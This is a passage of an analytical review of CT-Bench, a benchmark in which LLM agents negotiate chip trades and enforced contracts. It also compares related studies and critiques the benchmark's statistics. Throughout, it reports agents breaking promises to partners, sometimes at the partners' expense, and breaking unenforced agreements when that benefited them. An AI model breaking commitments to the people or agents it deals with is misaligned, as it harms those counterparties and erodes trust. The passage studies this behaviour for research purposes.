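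The measure of success is the group's surplus, meaning its total gains from trade. Qian and colleagues divided this by the highest surplus that a planner who knew all the values could achieve without making anyone worse off. In the version with three colours, groups of agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 62% of this maximum and groups of people reached 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42%.

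A "Bayesian agent", a program written specially for the game, reached 80%. It keeps a list of the values its opponents might have and removes those that their decisions contradict. If someone rejects two red chips for one blue, for example, the program drops every combination of values that would have made the offer attractive. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. The program had no more information than the others, so private values can't explain why GPT-4o and the people scored so much lower.

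GPT-4o and the people also reached their similar totals in different ways. In accepted offers, GPT-4o gave almost 1.8 chips for each chip it asked for and earned $0.44 per trade on average. People gave about one chip for each chip they asked for and earned $1.21. The Bayesian agent asked for slightly more chips than it gave and earned $3.17, although others often rejected its offers. GPT-4o's generosity did little harm when it traded with copies of itself, because whatever one agent gave away, another received. Against a tougher opponent, its principal would have earned less.

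Qian and colleagues also tested two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which tended to offer even swaps, as people did. About 90% of the models' offers were one chip for one chip, and they earned less than the people did. The same habit may explain some of the failures on CT-Bench's Asymmetric boards, where Red has a reason to trade only at an uneven price.

Better prompts can help agents trade. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, used the same bargaining game and wrote new prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of these agents reached 59.5% of the maximum surplus, compared with 53.7% for groups of people. Some of the apparent limits of models in trading may therefore come from their prompts.

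CT-Bench's results look higher than these because its measure includes points that players could have earned alone. If we count only the gain over making no deals, as Qian and colleagues do, its 0.81 for regular trading becomes about 62% of the possible gain, and its 0.77 for promises becomes about 54%. The match with GPT-4o's 62% is a coincidence, since the games and models differ. In both studies, LLM agents miss a substantial part of the possible gain even when trades take effect at once.

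### Broken promises in other games

CT-Bench's defection rates vary so widely that it is unclear whether they reflect the models or the game. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested promises in six one-shot games with nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read the rules, learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, and privately chose what to do. The researchers assigned the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same temptations. They asked each question five times and used the most common answer.

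On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, though many of those promises were not worth keeping. In one game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times their own. If a model has promised 5 and another player has announced 1, the model loses $7 by keeping its promise. Dropping to 1 earns it $1 and hurts nobody, since the lowest effort is still 1. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of those where they could gain only at the group's expense.

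The second kind of temptation is closer to Pay-for-Partner, where a player who keeps a promise gives up a chip and helps the other player. In Shi and colleagues' public goods game, for example, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. In a group of three, a player who promises all five tokens but contributes none ends up with 2.5 more than if they had kept the promise, and each of the others ends up with 2.5 less. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of cases, the same rate as an agent that breaks every promise to contribute anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42% to 49% of cases, depending on group size.

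Agents may have broken many of these promises without realizing it. Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most of the nine models, the reasoning in the majority of cases showed little or no sign that the model realized it was breaking its word. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation in CT-Bench, where the prompt lists the agent's past agreements and the agent has to state whether it will honour the one that has come due.

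The most reliable model in this study was Qwen3-30B, which broke only 29.4% of its promises overall and none in the public goods game. A model of the same name and size broke 94% in CT-Bench. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, since CT-Bench's prompt tells agents to be selfish, while Shi and colleagues told them to maximize their payout. Qwen3-30B may also have repeated the action it announced without working out what was best for it. It gave the same answer all five times in only 22% of cases, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in the effort game it took fewer than one in ten of the chances to gain without hurting anyone. A model's record of keeping promises in one game does not reliably predict what it will do in another.

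## How agents negotiate, record and execute a contract

Once two agents sign a CT-Bench contract, the game's software makes the agreed transfers for them. It therefore matters less how reliably they keep promises and more how they reach and record an agreement, since they can still agree to the wrong terms.

### From the first offer to the last move

The agents negotiate before anyone moves or trades. Red always opens, and the two have up to eight turns to agree. They have the same information and instructions as in the ordinary game. A player accepts by ending a message with the word "agree". If neither player accepts within the eight turns, the agents play without a contract.

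The ordinary rules still apply afterwards, so a contract that covers only part of what a player needs can be useful if the two players arrange the rest through trades or promises along the way.

Wyse and colleagues tested three types of contract. All three rely on a *judge model*, a separate language model that summarizes or interprets the players' agreement. The judge was always Qwen-3-235B, which was also one of the six models that played the game.

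| | Prog-Trading | NL-Trading | Prog-Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the negotiation | Who pays for which squares | Who pays for which squares | How many points, from 0 to 20, each player gives the other on reaching the goal |
| Record | The judge's list of squares | The whole conversation | The judge's summary of the amounts |
| Acceptance | Both write "agree", then confirm the list | Both write "agree" | Both write "agree", then confirm the summary |
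| Trigger | A player tries to enter a listed square | A player tries to enter a square that the judge considers part of the deal | A player reaches the goal |
| If something goes wrong | A giver without the right chip scores 0 | If the judge finds that the deal doesn't apply, the player who is moving has to pay | A player who never finishes owes nothing |

### Contracts about squares

In Prog-Trading, the judge condenses the conversation into a list in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Each entry names a square, a giver, a receiver and a colour. Both players see the list and must approve it before it takes effect, and they can consult it for the rest of the game. When the receiver tries to enter a listed square, the program takes a chip of the right colour from the giver and uses it for the move. Unlike under Pay-for-Partner, the giver cannot refuse.

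A giver who doesn't have the chip immediately gets a score of 0. A player can lose 70 points this way over a chip worth 5, and Wyse and colleagues mention no compensation for the partner left without the chip. A sensible contract should rarely trigger this penalty, because each player starts with twice as many chips of its own colour as the board has squares of that colour. That is enough for both players to cross every one of those squares once. But a careless contract that made Red supply a blue chip could easily trigger it, because Red starts with no blue chips.

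NL-Trading begins with the same negotiation, in which the agents have to settle the terms square by square. Their agreement is therefore less free-form than the phrase "natural-language contract" suggests. Whenever a player proposes a move, the judge rereads the entire conversation instead of consulting a list of terms. If the judge decides that the agreement applies, the chip changes hands as in Prog-Trading. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply.

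### Contracts about points

A Prog-Points contract is a side payment that depends on the result and doesn't mention squares or chips. When the game ends, the program moves the points from one agent's final score to the other's. The payment is limited to 20 points, which equals the bonus for finishing, so it can never push a score below zero.

Such a contract can make helping worthwhile, though it doesn't oblige anyone to help. On the invented board where Blue needed a single red chip, an even swap left Red with the same 70 points it could get alone. If Blue signs a contract to pay Red 10 points on reaching the goal, the same swap leaves Red with 80 points and Blue with 60.

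The contract also works with promises. If Red gives up a chip worth 5 points for Blue's step to B1, it later receives 10 points, so it gains by keeping its word. Red finishes with 75 points and Blue with 65, the same as when both kept their promises in the earlier example, but Red no longer needs to find a new route or trust Blue.

In an example response from Wyse and colleagues, an agent reasons this way. The other player offers it two blue chips for two red ones. The agent does not need blue chips for its route, but it accepts the trade because a contract will give it 2 points if the other player finishes.

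CT-Bench can enforce all this because its software controls every chip and point. Agents outside a game need another means of enforcement. Marro reports in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that agents in a project funded by the British research agency ARIA wrote their agreements as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain.

### Two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate

Wyse and colleagues publish a full Prog-Trading negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 on board 24. This board is Mutually Dependent, so each player needs two chips from the other. The table lists the proposals in order, with squares labelled as on the invented board. The colours are those of the chips in each proposal and don't always match the colours of the squares.

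| Proposal | Chips from Red for Blue's moves | Chips from Blue for Red's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Red's first offer | Red at B1, red at C1 | Blue at A2, blue at B1 |
| Red's second offer | Red at C1, red at D4, green at D3 | Blue at A2, blue at C2, blue at D3 |
| Final agreement | Red at C1, red at D2, green at D4 | Blue at A2, blue at C2, blue at D3 |

Red's first offer contradicts itself by treating B1 as a red square for Blue and a blue square for Red. B1 is blue, so Blue needs no help there. Red also asks for chips at both A2 and B1, calling them its first two moves, but they are alternatives for its first move, and a player can't step from one to the other.

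Blue pointed out the error at B1 but then mistakenly asked for a red chip at D4, which is the green goal, and overlooked D2, a red square on its route. Red copied this mistake into its second offer and added a green chip for D3, which is blue. Blue then checked its route one step at a time and found that it would get stuck in front of D2. It proposed a corrected list of six squares, and both players agreed to it after a total of six messages.

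They were just as confused about how much they needed each other, even though the prompt had told both players which chips each of them was missing. Blue said it lacked two red chips, but claimed in the same message that it could avoid the red squares by taking a longer route. No such route exists on a Mutually Dependent board. Blue may have been bluffing, but Red replied "Your summary is correct" and added the green chip to its offer. Red also threatened to go alone, although both squares next to the start are blue and it couldn't have made a single move. Blue later said it couldn't reach the goal without a red chip at D2, and a few lines further on threatened again to finish alone.

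The contract still allows the highest possible joint reward. If both players follow the routes they described, each gives up six chips in total and ends up with 70 points. Blue had two green chips of its own and didn't need the one from Red, but it makes up for the third blue chip that Red requested. Red didn't need the third blue chip, since two are enough to finish on any board of this type.

Blue's last check mattered because, if the two had signed the second offer, the program would have carried it out exactly and left Blue in front of D2 without a red chip. Blue would then have needed to get one through an ordinary trade or promise, from a partner that might already have received everything it needed.

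Other models made similar mistakes. In another game on a Mutually Dependent board, Llama Maverick noted that it had 14 blue chips to give, then objected that its partner, Red, had no red chips to offer in return, although Red starts every game with 14. Prog-Points makes such errors less likely because the players only have to agree on one or two numbers, though they can still agree on a very uneven split, such as 18 points to 0.

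### How often agents signed

Most negotiations ended in a contract. The table shows the share of games in which the players accepted one. The figures for individual models come from Pay-for-Partner games.

| Model | Prog-Points | NL-Trading | Prog-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 57% | 54% |
| Llama Maverick | 90% | 95% | 91% |
| Llama Scout | 90% | 93% | 91% |
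| Qwen-3-235B | 91% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 99% | 96% | 82% |
| All models, Pay-for-Partner | 92% | 87% | 80% |
| All models, regular trading | 94% | 89% | 73% |

Prog-Trading and NL-Trading start with the same negotiation, so the gap between them probably arises afterwards. In Prog-Trading, an agent can write "agree" and then reject the judge's list, because the judge made a mistake or because the agent notices a problem in the written terms. Prog-Points requires the same second confirmation and still has the highest acceptance rate, perhaps because a couple of numbers are easier to check than a list of squares.

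The high acceptance rates with Prog-Points suggest that the models often signed without considering what they would gain. On the Independent boards, a quarter of the total, the players can reach the highest joint reward without making a deal, so no contract can make both better off. If agents signed only when they strictly benefited, as the prompt requires, they would sign nothing on these boards, and their acceptance rate could not exceed 75%. Every model exceeded that rate with Prog-Points, and GPT-4.1 signed in every game, including those in which neither player needed anything. This can be harmless, since the promised points cancel out if each player promises the other 5.

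Haiku 4.5 was the most reluctant to sign. Its signing rate averages about 64% across the three contract types in the table, slightly below the 67% that Wyse and colleagues state in their text. Some of its refusals may have been sensible, but not all were. On one Asymmetric board, it wrote that there was "no rational basis" for negotiating a contract because it could reach the goal without help, although a payment from Blue could have left both players better off.

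Newer models reach agreement even more often when they have longer to talk. In ContractSim, Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation of supply contracts, pairs drawn from Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations of up to 50 rounds each.

### How well the judge interprets a conversation

NL-Trading works only if the judge interprets the players' agreement correctly. On board 24, it would have had to work out from six argumentative messages that Red's early request for a blue chip at B1 no longer counted. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under NL-Trading contracts and found three errors, a rate of 0.26%. In all three, the judge confused a square in the contract with one nearby. In one game, it let Blue enter C1 at Red's expense, although the contract covered only C2 and C3.

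This check can't detect moves that the judge wrongly refused, and those errors could do more harm. When the judge wrongly approves a move, the giver loses one chip, or 5 points, but a wrongly refused move can leave a player stuck with a score of 0. The judge's overall accuracy is therefore less certain than it would seem from the 0.26%.

There is less evidence about the summaries that the judge writes for Prog-Trading and Prog-Points, but the players can catch mistakes in them before they sign. Current models also seem able to handle the task. In ContractSim, Gemini 3.6 Flash translated the agents' written agreements into structured terms, and Sajja and Zimmermann checked the results by hand and found no errors.

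Prog-Trading records contracts in code and NL-Trading records them in ordinary language, but the two formats are harder to compare because only Prog-Trading gives the players a short, final summary of the terms that both must confirm. Under NL-Trading, two agents can each write "agree" with different squares in mind and discover the misunderstanding only when the judge rules on a move. The lower joint reward under NL-Trading may therefore be due to the missing confirmation as much as to the use of ordinary language. An experiment could separate these effects by having the judge write a summary in plain English, ask both players to confirm it, and then interpret only that text during the game.

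## How much contracts raised joint reward

Only one of CT-Bench's three contract types, Prog-Trading, raised joint reward by much, and it did so mainly in games where the agents would otherwise have depended on promises. Wyse and colleagues report these averages of normalized joint reward across all six models and 80 boards. The figure after each ± is the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation between games.

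| Contract | With promises (Pay-for-Partner) | With regular trading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| Prog-Points | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| Prog-Trading | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.02 |
| NL-Trading | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |

With promises, Prog-Trading raised joint reward by 0.12, or about 16 points per game, which is half of what the agents had been missing. With regular trading, it raised joint reward by 0.03, or about 4 points per game, which is a sixth of what they had been missing. The share of games in which both players finished rose from 60% to 79% with promises and from 65% to 71% with trading.

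The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but the contrast would be much sharper for ideal selfish players, with a rise from 0.5 to 1.0 under promises and no gain under regular trading. The gap was narrower for the real agents because they missed some trades and were generous with promises.

Prog-Trading contracts made promises less necessary without making the agents much more likely to keep them. Agents with a Prog-Trading contract made 38% fewer promise deals, and they still broke 29% of their promises, compared with 32% without a contract.

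### Did contracts beat trading?

On every board, the two players can reach the full 140 points by swapping a few chips and taking shortest routes. Wyse and colleagues' conclusion that contracts can improve outcomes "beyond what is possible with regular trading" therefore can't be literally true. A contract can only help agents that fail to find or accept the right swaps.

The weaker claim, that contracts improved on trading, depends on the right-hand column of the table. Only Prog-Trading noticeably raised joint reward there, from 0.81 to 0.84. Prog-Points raised it by 0.01, and NL-Trading lowered it by 0.08. The gain that Wyse and colleagues highlight as statistically significant, from 0.77 to 0.89, is over promises, not over trading.

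The best result with a contract was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for trading alone, but some of that difference is unrelated to contracts because the comparison also replaces immediate swaps with promises. Haiku 4.5 accounts for more than a third of the difference, yet it did almost as well with promises alone (0.91) as with promises and a contract (0.93), and much worse with trading (0.76). Llama Maverick also did better with promises alone than with trading. The comparison might still interest someone designing a marketplace who can offer either immediate swaps or promises backed by contracts.

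For GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models, the contract seems to explain the improvement over trading alone. All three did worse with promises without a contract than with trading, but better with promises and a contract than with trading alone.

Oddly, Prog-Trading worked better when combined with promises than with regular trading. Five of the six models scored higher with promises, although immediate swaps should be at least as useful to a competent player as promises that the other side can break. Haiku 4.5's poor results with trades explain nearly half of the difference. The agents also signed fewer Prog-Trading contracts under regular trading, which may explain some of the rest.

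Even the gain of 0.03 over trading may not come from enforcement. Agents that negotiate a contract can talk freely first, while agents without one can only send each other offers in a fixed format. Talking freely could help agents spot a useful swap whether or not a program enforces the result.

Talking can greatly raise joint reward even without enforcement. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied a game in which two agents buy resources from a shared pool for their private projects, and both get nothing if they order more than the pool holds. When their goals conflicted most, the agents reached 18% of the highest possible joint reward without talking and 63% when they could exchange messages first. When their goals were fully compatible, talking raised the figure from 57% to 87%.

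CT-Bench has no version in which the agents talk without signing anything, so it can't separate the value of talking from the value of enforcement. NL-Trading includes both and still had poor results, so the two together don't guarantee a gain.

### The models that gained

The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives each model's change in normalized joint reward compared with its games without a contract.

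| Model | Prog-Trading, promises | Prog-Trading, trading | NL-Trading, promises | NL-Trading, trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Haiku 4.5 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Llama Maverick | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Llama Scout | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-3-235B | +0.24 | 0.00 | +0.15 | −0.16 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.30 | +0.06 | +0.08 | −0.18 |

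Almost all of Prog-Trading's gain over promises comes from three models. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90, and Qwen-3-30B from 0.52 to 0.82. The other three barely changed.

How often a model broke its promises only partly predicts how much it gained. Qwen-3-30B, which broke 94% of its promises, gained the most, and Haiku 4.5, which broke 1%, gained little. But Llama Scout broke 53% and gained nothing from Prog-Trading, while GPT-4.1 broke 23% and gained 0.16. A model's joint reward without a contract is a better predictor. The three models that gained had the lowest joint rewards with promises, and with Prog-Trading no model scored below 0.82. Llama Maverick, at 0.97, had almost nothing left to gain.

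Contracts also improved on regular trading most for the models that had traded worst, though these gains were smaller than the gains over promises. Qwen-3-30B, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 had traded worst, and each gained 0.06, while the other three gained at most 0.02. Some of this could be luck, because a model that scores low partly by chance will tend to do better the next time, but the gains over promises are too large to explain that way.

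### The boards on which they gained

On Independent boards, a contract can't improve the result because both players can finish alone. On Mutually Dependent boards with promises, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with Prog-Trading and 46% with NL-Trading. Wyse and colleagues don't state the corresponding figures for Asymmetric boards in their text, but the overall averages imply them if both players always finish on Independent boards.

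| Both players finish, with promises | Mutually Dependent boards | Asymmetric boards (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 61% | 40% |
| Prog-Trading | 79% | 68% |
| NL-Trading | 46% | 41% |

The calculation fits another of the paper's results. Blue's average score on Asymmetric boards was 68% higher with Prog-Trading than without a contract, about the increase we would expect if Blue reached the goal in 68% of games instead of 40%. Because half of all boards are Asymmetric, they account for about three-quarters of the additional games in which both players finished.

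GPT-4.1 is the clearest example of this. On Mutually Dependent boards, two copies of it averaged 60.9 points each with promises and 63.5 with Prog-Trading, so the contract made little difference there. Nearly all of its gain must therefore come from Asymmetric boards, where the same kind of calculation gives a normalized joint reward of about 0.50 without a contract and 0.81 with one. The 0.50 means that Red almost never helped Blue without a contract, and negotiating one often led Red to help.

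Qwen-3-30B gained on both types of board. On Mutually Dependent boards, its average score rose from 5.8 points per player to 50. The contract solved the problem that the house example illustrates, which is that neither copy could otherwise rely on the other to deliver.

With regular trading, the agents already scored 0.93 on Mutually Dependent boards without a contract. Prog-Points did best there, at 0.95, so Prog-Trading's overall gain must come mostly from Asymmetric boards. Its average on those boards works out to at least 0.70, compared with about 0.66 without a contract, so Red often left Blue stranded even with a contract.

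### Why payments for finishing did so little

On Asymmetric boards, Prog-Points raised joint reward by only 0.01 under either rule. In theory, it should have been very effective there, because it can give Red a reason to help.

GPT-4.1 signed a Prog-Points contract in every game with promises, but its joint reward rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. On Asymmetric boards, its calculated average stayed at about 0.50. Some of the contracts it signed gave Red a strong reason to help. On board 53, Blue needed a single red chip and agreed to give Red 18 points on reaching the goal. Red could have earned those points by giving up a chip worth 5. But the two copies of GPT-4.1 never both beat their outside options in the same game, across five games on each of the 40 Asymmetric boards.

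A likely reason is that Prog-Points leaves the most important step to the agents, whereas Prog-Trading leaves it to the program. The Prog-Points contract sets the reward for helping, but Blue still has to ask for the chip, and Red has to notice that a request it would normally refuse is now profitable.

The agents' behaviour near the goal also suggests that they responded weakly to incentives. Players that controlled their partner's last step before the goal broke 21% of their promises with Prog-Points, compared with 30% without a contract. A purely selfish player would have kept every promise, because a payment of more than 5 points was at stake. With such players, a guaranteed payment would be nearly as good as a guaranteed chip, but with these models it was much worse.

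### When the partners differ

The 320 games between different models show how much a contract's value depends on the partner. All of these games used promises and Mutually Dependent boards. The table gives the sum of both players' average scores for each pair. The first model named played Red and moved first.

| Pair | Promises kept without a contract | No contract | Prog-Points | Prog-Trading | NL-Trading |
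|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 130 | 131 | 120 | 97 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 83% | 134 | 128 | 120 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 11% | 8 | 4 | 101 | 43 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 28% | 55 | 39 | 114 | 79 |

In the games with Qwen-3-30B, which had broken nearly all its promises, Prog-Trading raised joint reward from 8 to 101 points when GPT-4.1 moved first and from 55 to 114 when Qwen-3-30B did. The program collected the chips, so Qwen-3-30B's unreliability no longer mattered much.

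GPT-4.1 also broke promises. It was fairly reliable with Haiku 4.5, but when it moved first against Qwen-3-30B, it kept only 6 of its 22 promises, possibly because Qwen had stopped cooperating. If so, one unreliable agent can lead a fairly reliable one to break its promises too, and an enforced contract prevents both problems.

Prog-Points gave no such protection. In those games GPT-4.1 averaged 0.1 points when it moved first and 3.9 when it moved second, about the same as without a contract. A player promised a share of its partner's score gains nothing from it if neither player reaches the goal.

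With Haiku 4.5 as the partner, Prog-Trading lowered joint reward by 10 to 14 points. These two models had kept most of their promises, so there were few broken promises for the contract to prevent, and it created new ways to fail, such as leaving out a necessary square. Joint reward for two copies of Haiku 4.5 also fell, from a perfect 140 to 130.

However, each of these averages comes from only 20 boards. A drop of 10 points per game means that about three more players failed to finish across the 20 games, which could easily be chance. The gains with Qwen-3-30B are far too large to be chance.

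Prog-Trading therefore helps a great deal with an unreliable partner but seems to reduce reward slightly with a reliable one. An agent that deals with strangers often can't tell in advance whether a partner is reliable, so accepting the small loss may be sensible.

### Why the natural-language contract did worse

Under regular trading, agents with an NL-Trading contract did worse than agents with no contract. Nearly all of the loss came from Mutually Dependent boards, where normalized joint reward fell from 0.93 to 0.64.

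The amount the contracts covered doesn't seem to explain the difference. On Mutually Dependent boards, contracts of either type covered about 2.6 squares per game. Players on these boards need four chips from each other in total, so the average contract left them one or two chips short.

Agents' responses to the missing chips differed much more between the two contract types. With promises, agents with a Prog-Trading contract proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4, while agents with an NL-Trading contract proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. With regular trading, the average trade volume was 3.28 under Prog-Trading and 1.95 under NL-Trading.

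Wyse and colleagues also examined why agents declined to trade. With promises, these agents cited their contract as a reason in 94% of cases under NL-Trading and 74% under Prog-Trading. With regular trading, the figures were 86% and 60%. The researchers conclude that agents "over-anchor" on natural-language contracts, relying on them too heavily and no longer looking for the trades they still need.

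This describes the agents' behaviour well, but it doesn't explain why a conversation should have this effect more often than a list. The missing confirmation step may be one reason. Without a final list to compare with its route, an agent may wrongly believe that the contract covers a missing square. It would then say that it has a contract and doesn't need to trade. We can't tell from the percentages whether it overlooked the gap or ignored it.

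Research on long conversations supports the idea that a clear final statement helps. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote tasks as dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws earlier requests. The models' average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information. The models did better when given the correct final version of the request, but still worse than when they received the whole task in one message. A negotiation has the same structure, since each counteroffer replaces part of the previous one.

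Agents can also lose track of agreements they made. Yao and colleagues used a judge model to look for agents that agreed on a plan and then acted against it, and it found this in 17% of rounds. In some of these cases, the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new one from scratch when buying, without mentioning its proposal. Showing the agent a confirmed list of agreements before each move might prevent this.

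But Yao and colleagues also found evidence that agents over-anchor, settling on an early agreement too soon, even when they have clear information. In one test, they showed both agents all the details of each other's projects, much as CT-Bench shows each player the other's chips and route. The agents misunderstood each other far less, but they repeated plans that could have been better, without changing them, in 47% of cases, up from 23%.

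A shorter record might even help for a reason unrelated to its content. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to imitate their own earlier responses when they can see a long history. A small Qwen model averaged 54.4 across eight tasks with its full history, 68.8 when software summarized the history, and 68.9 when software periodically deleted most of it without summarizing. If CT-Bench's players reread the whole negotiation during the game, some of Prog-Trading's advantage could come from having less old text in view.

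Neither explanation accounts for every model. Under regular trading, GPT-4.1's average trade volume fell from 1.48 to zero once it had NL-Trading contracts, but its joint reward rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. Qwen-3-30B traded a little more with the contracts, and its joint reward fell from 0.74 to 0.56. These figures cover all board types, so they don't refute the explanation for Mutually Dependent boards, but a lack of later trades can't be the whole explanation.

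Qwen-3-30B's results with promises suggest a further problem. On Mutually Dependent boards, NL-Trading raised its average from 5.8 to 42.5 points per player. Together with its overall score of 0.60, this implies an average of only about 0.60 on the remaining boards, where two players who ignored each other would average 0.67. The contracts may therefore have led some players to miss points they could have earned alone, perhaps because they followed routes that depended on payments they never received.

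A judge that wrongly refused to apply a contract could cause the same damage. Such refusals are probably not the main cause on Mutually Dependent boards, because the judge approved about as many contract moves there as the program carried out under Prog-Trading.

With promises, NL-Trading raised joint reward for GPT-4.1 and both Qwen models, which had done poorly without a contract, but greatly lowered it for Haiku 4.5 and Llama Maverick, which had done well without one. It also helped when GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B played each other. Even a poorly recorded contract can help when agents fail to make or keep promises, but it is a bad substitute for promises that already work.

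### How firm the numbers are

Except for GPT-4.1 with promises, each model played only once per board under each set of rules, so small differences can be misleading. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the same set of tasks. The success rate based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt they counted, so they warn that improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise. Prog-Trading's gain over regular trading is about that size.

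In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one system led another by 0.054 after a single run on five tasks, but by only 0.0035 after three runs.

CT-Bench is less vulnerable than this because it averages over more games. When GPT-4.1 replayed the same board, its normalized joint reward typically varied by about 0.09. Averaging over 80 boards cancels most of that variation and leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.01 for one model and less for the average of six. If the other models are about as consistent, the gain of 0.03 over trading is probably real for these models on these boards.

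Repeating the games also did not change the ranking of contract types for GPT-4.1. The share of games in which both players finished changed by about 3 percentage points or less for Prog-Trading and Prog-Points. It changed by 10 points for NL-Trading, so the single-run results for that contract are less reliable.

The gain for another model is much less certain. If we treat the six models as a sample of LLM agents in general, the average gain is 0.03 over trading (95% interval from about zero to 0.07) and 0.12 over promises (about −0.03 to 0.26). The second interval is wider because three models gained a lot and three gained almost nothing. Wyse and colleagues found a statistically significant gain over promises, which is convincing for the models they tested but doesn't mean that any given model will benefit.

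Some of the published intervals also look too narrow. GPT-4.1's interval of ±0.02 with promises appears to have been calculated as if five games on the same board were five independent results. Since results vary much more between boards than between repeated games on one board, an interval meant to cover new boards would be closer to ±0.05. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes a better method for such comparisons, which is to repeatedly draw random sets of tasks and calculate the difference between two systems on each set. CT-Bench suits this method because the agents play the same boards with and without a contract.

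Self-play is another limitation, and its effect is hard to predict. In CT-Bench, GPT-4.1 did far worse with Qwen-3-30B than with a copy of itself when the agents had only promises to rely on. In Yao and colleagues' game, pairs of different models often did better than pairs of the same model. When goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together reached 80% of the maximum, while same-model pairs reached 64% and 68%. A marketplace would contain many combinations of different models, but Wyse and colleagues tested only two, on a single type of board.

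The models are also being replaced by newer ones. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists Haiku 4.5 as active, alongside the newer Haiku 5.5. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable models capture more of the available gains when they bargain. If that holds in CT-Bench, newer models will miss fewer useful swaps, and the small advantage of contracts over trading will shrink further.

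As models improve, the gain from contracts over promises could grow or shrink. A better model should find more deals worth promising, but it should also recognize more often when it would benefit from breaking a promise. In ContractSim, Sajja and Zimmermann found that current agents broke unenforced agreements when doing so benefited them. An enforced contract would remain valuable with such partners, however well the agents bargained.

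## Who receives the gains

A higher joint reward can leave one player worse off. On the invented board where Blue needs one red chip, Red could give it away. That would double the joint reward from 70 to 140 points, but Red would end up with 65, which is 5 fewer than it can get alone, so a selfish Red should refuse.

Even in theory, the agent who proposes a contract can keep the whole gain, as Susan could with Roberto. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), an earlier version of Haupt and colleagues' work, describes this as no problem for a fleet of robots that has to coordinate on locations, but as clearly unfair in other settings. An agent that took CT-Bench's prompt literally would sign a contract only if its partner left it at least a small gain.

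### How often both players gained

On Asymmetric boards, Red's outside option is 70 points and Blue's is 0. Wyse and colleagues report how often both players beat their own outside options in the same game.

| Contract | With promises | With regular trading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% |
| Prog-Points | 10% | 26% |
| Prog-Trading | 6% | 17% |
| NL-Trading | 9% | 13% |

Each type of contract produced some mutual gains where promises alone had produced none. But agents that combined promises with a contract still achieved fewer mutual gains than agents that could only trade.

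With regular trading, Prog-Points raised the share from 20% to 26%. Almost all of this increase came from Llama Scout, which rose from 15% to 47%. Prog-Trading lowered the share slightly, mainly because Qwen-3-235B fell from 40% to 17% and Llama Maverick from 42% to 30%. Each average covers 240 games, so changes of 3 to 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

Prog-Trading mainly helped Blue. Blue's average score rose by 68% with promises, while Red's did not change significantly. Blue reached the goal in about 68% of these games, but both players beat their outside options in only 6%. So in about nine out of ten games in which Blue reached the goal, Red did no better than it could have alone.

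Immediate trades helped Blue less often than contracts did, but they were more likely to benefit both players. With regular trading and no contract, Blue reached the goal in about a third of the games, and Red also gained in roughly three-fifths of those.

Much of Prog-Trading's gain in joint reward therefore came from contracts that a strictly selfish Red would have refused. A model that followed the prompt more carefully might demand better terms, and both players would then gain. It might instead refuse to sign, which would leave Blue stuck again.

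### Why even terms gave Red nothing

On Asymmetric boards, 49% of Prog-Trading contracts had each player pay for the same number of squares. Such a contract looks fair, but like an even swap of chips, it gives Red no reason to sign, because Red gains only if Blue pays for more squares than Red pays for in return.

Red must also leave the route that the prompt lists for it, which never includes a blue square on these boards. Otherwise Red gives up chips and gets nothing back.

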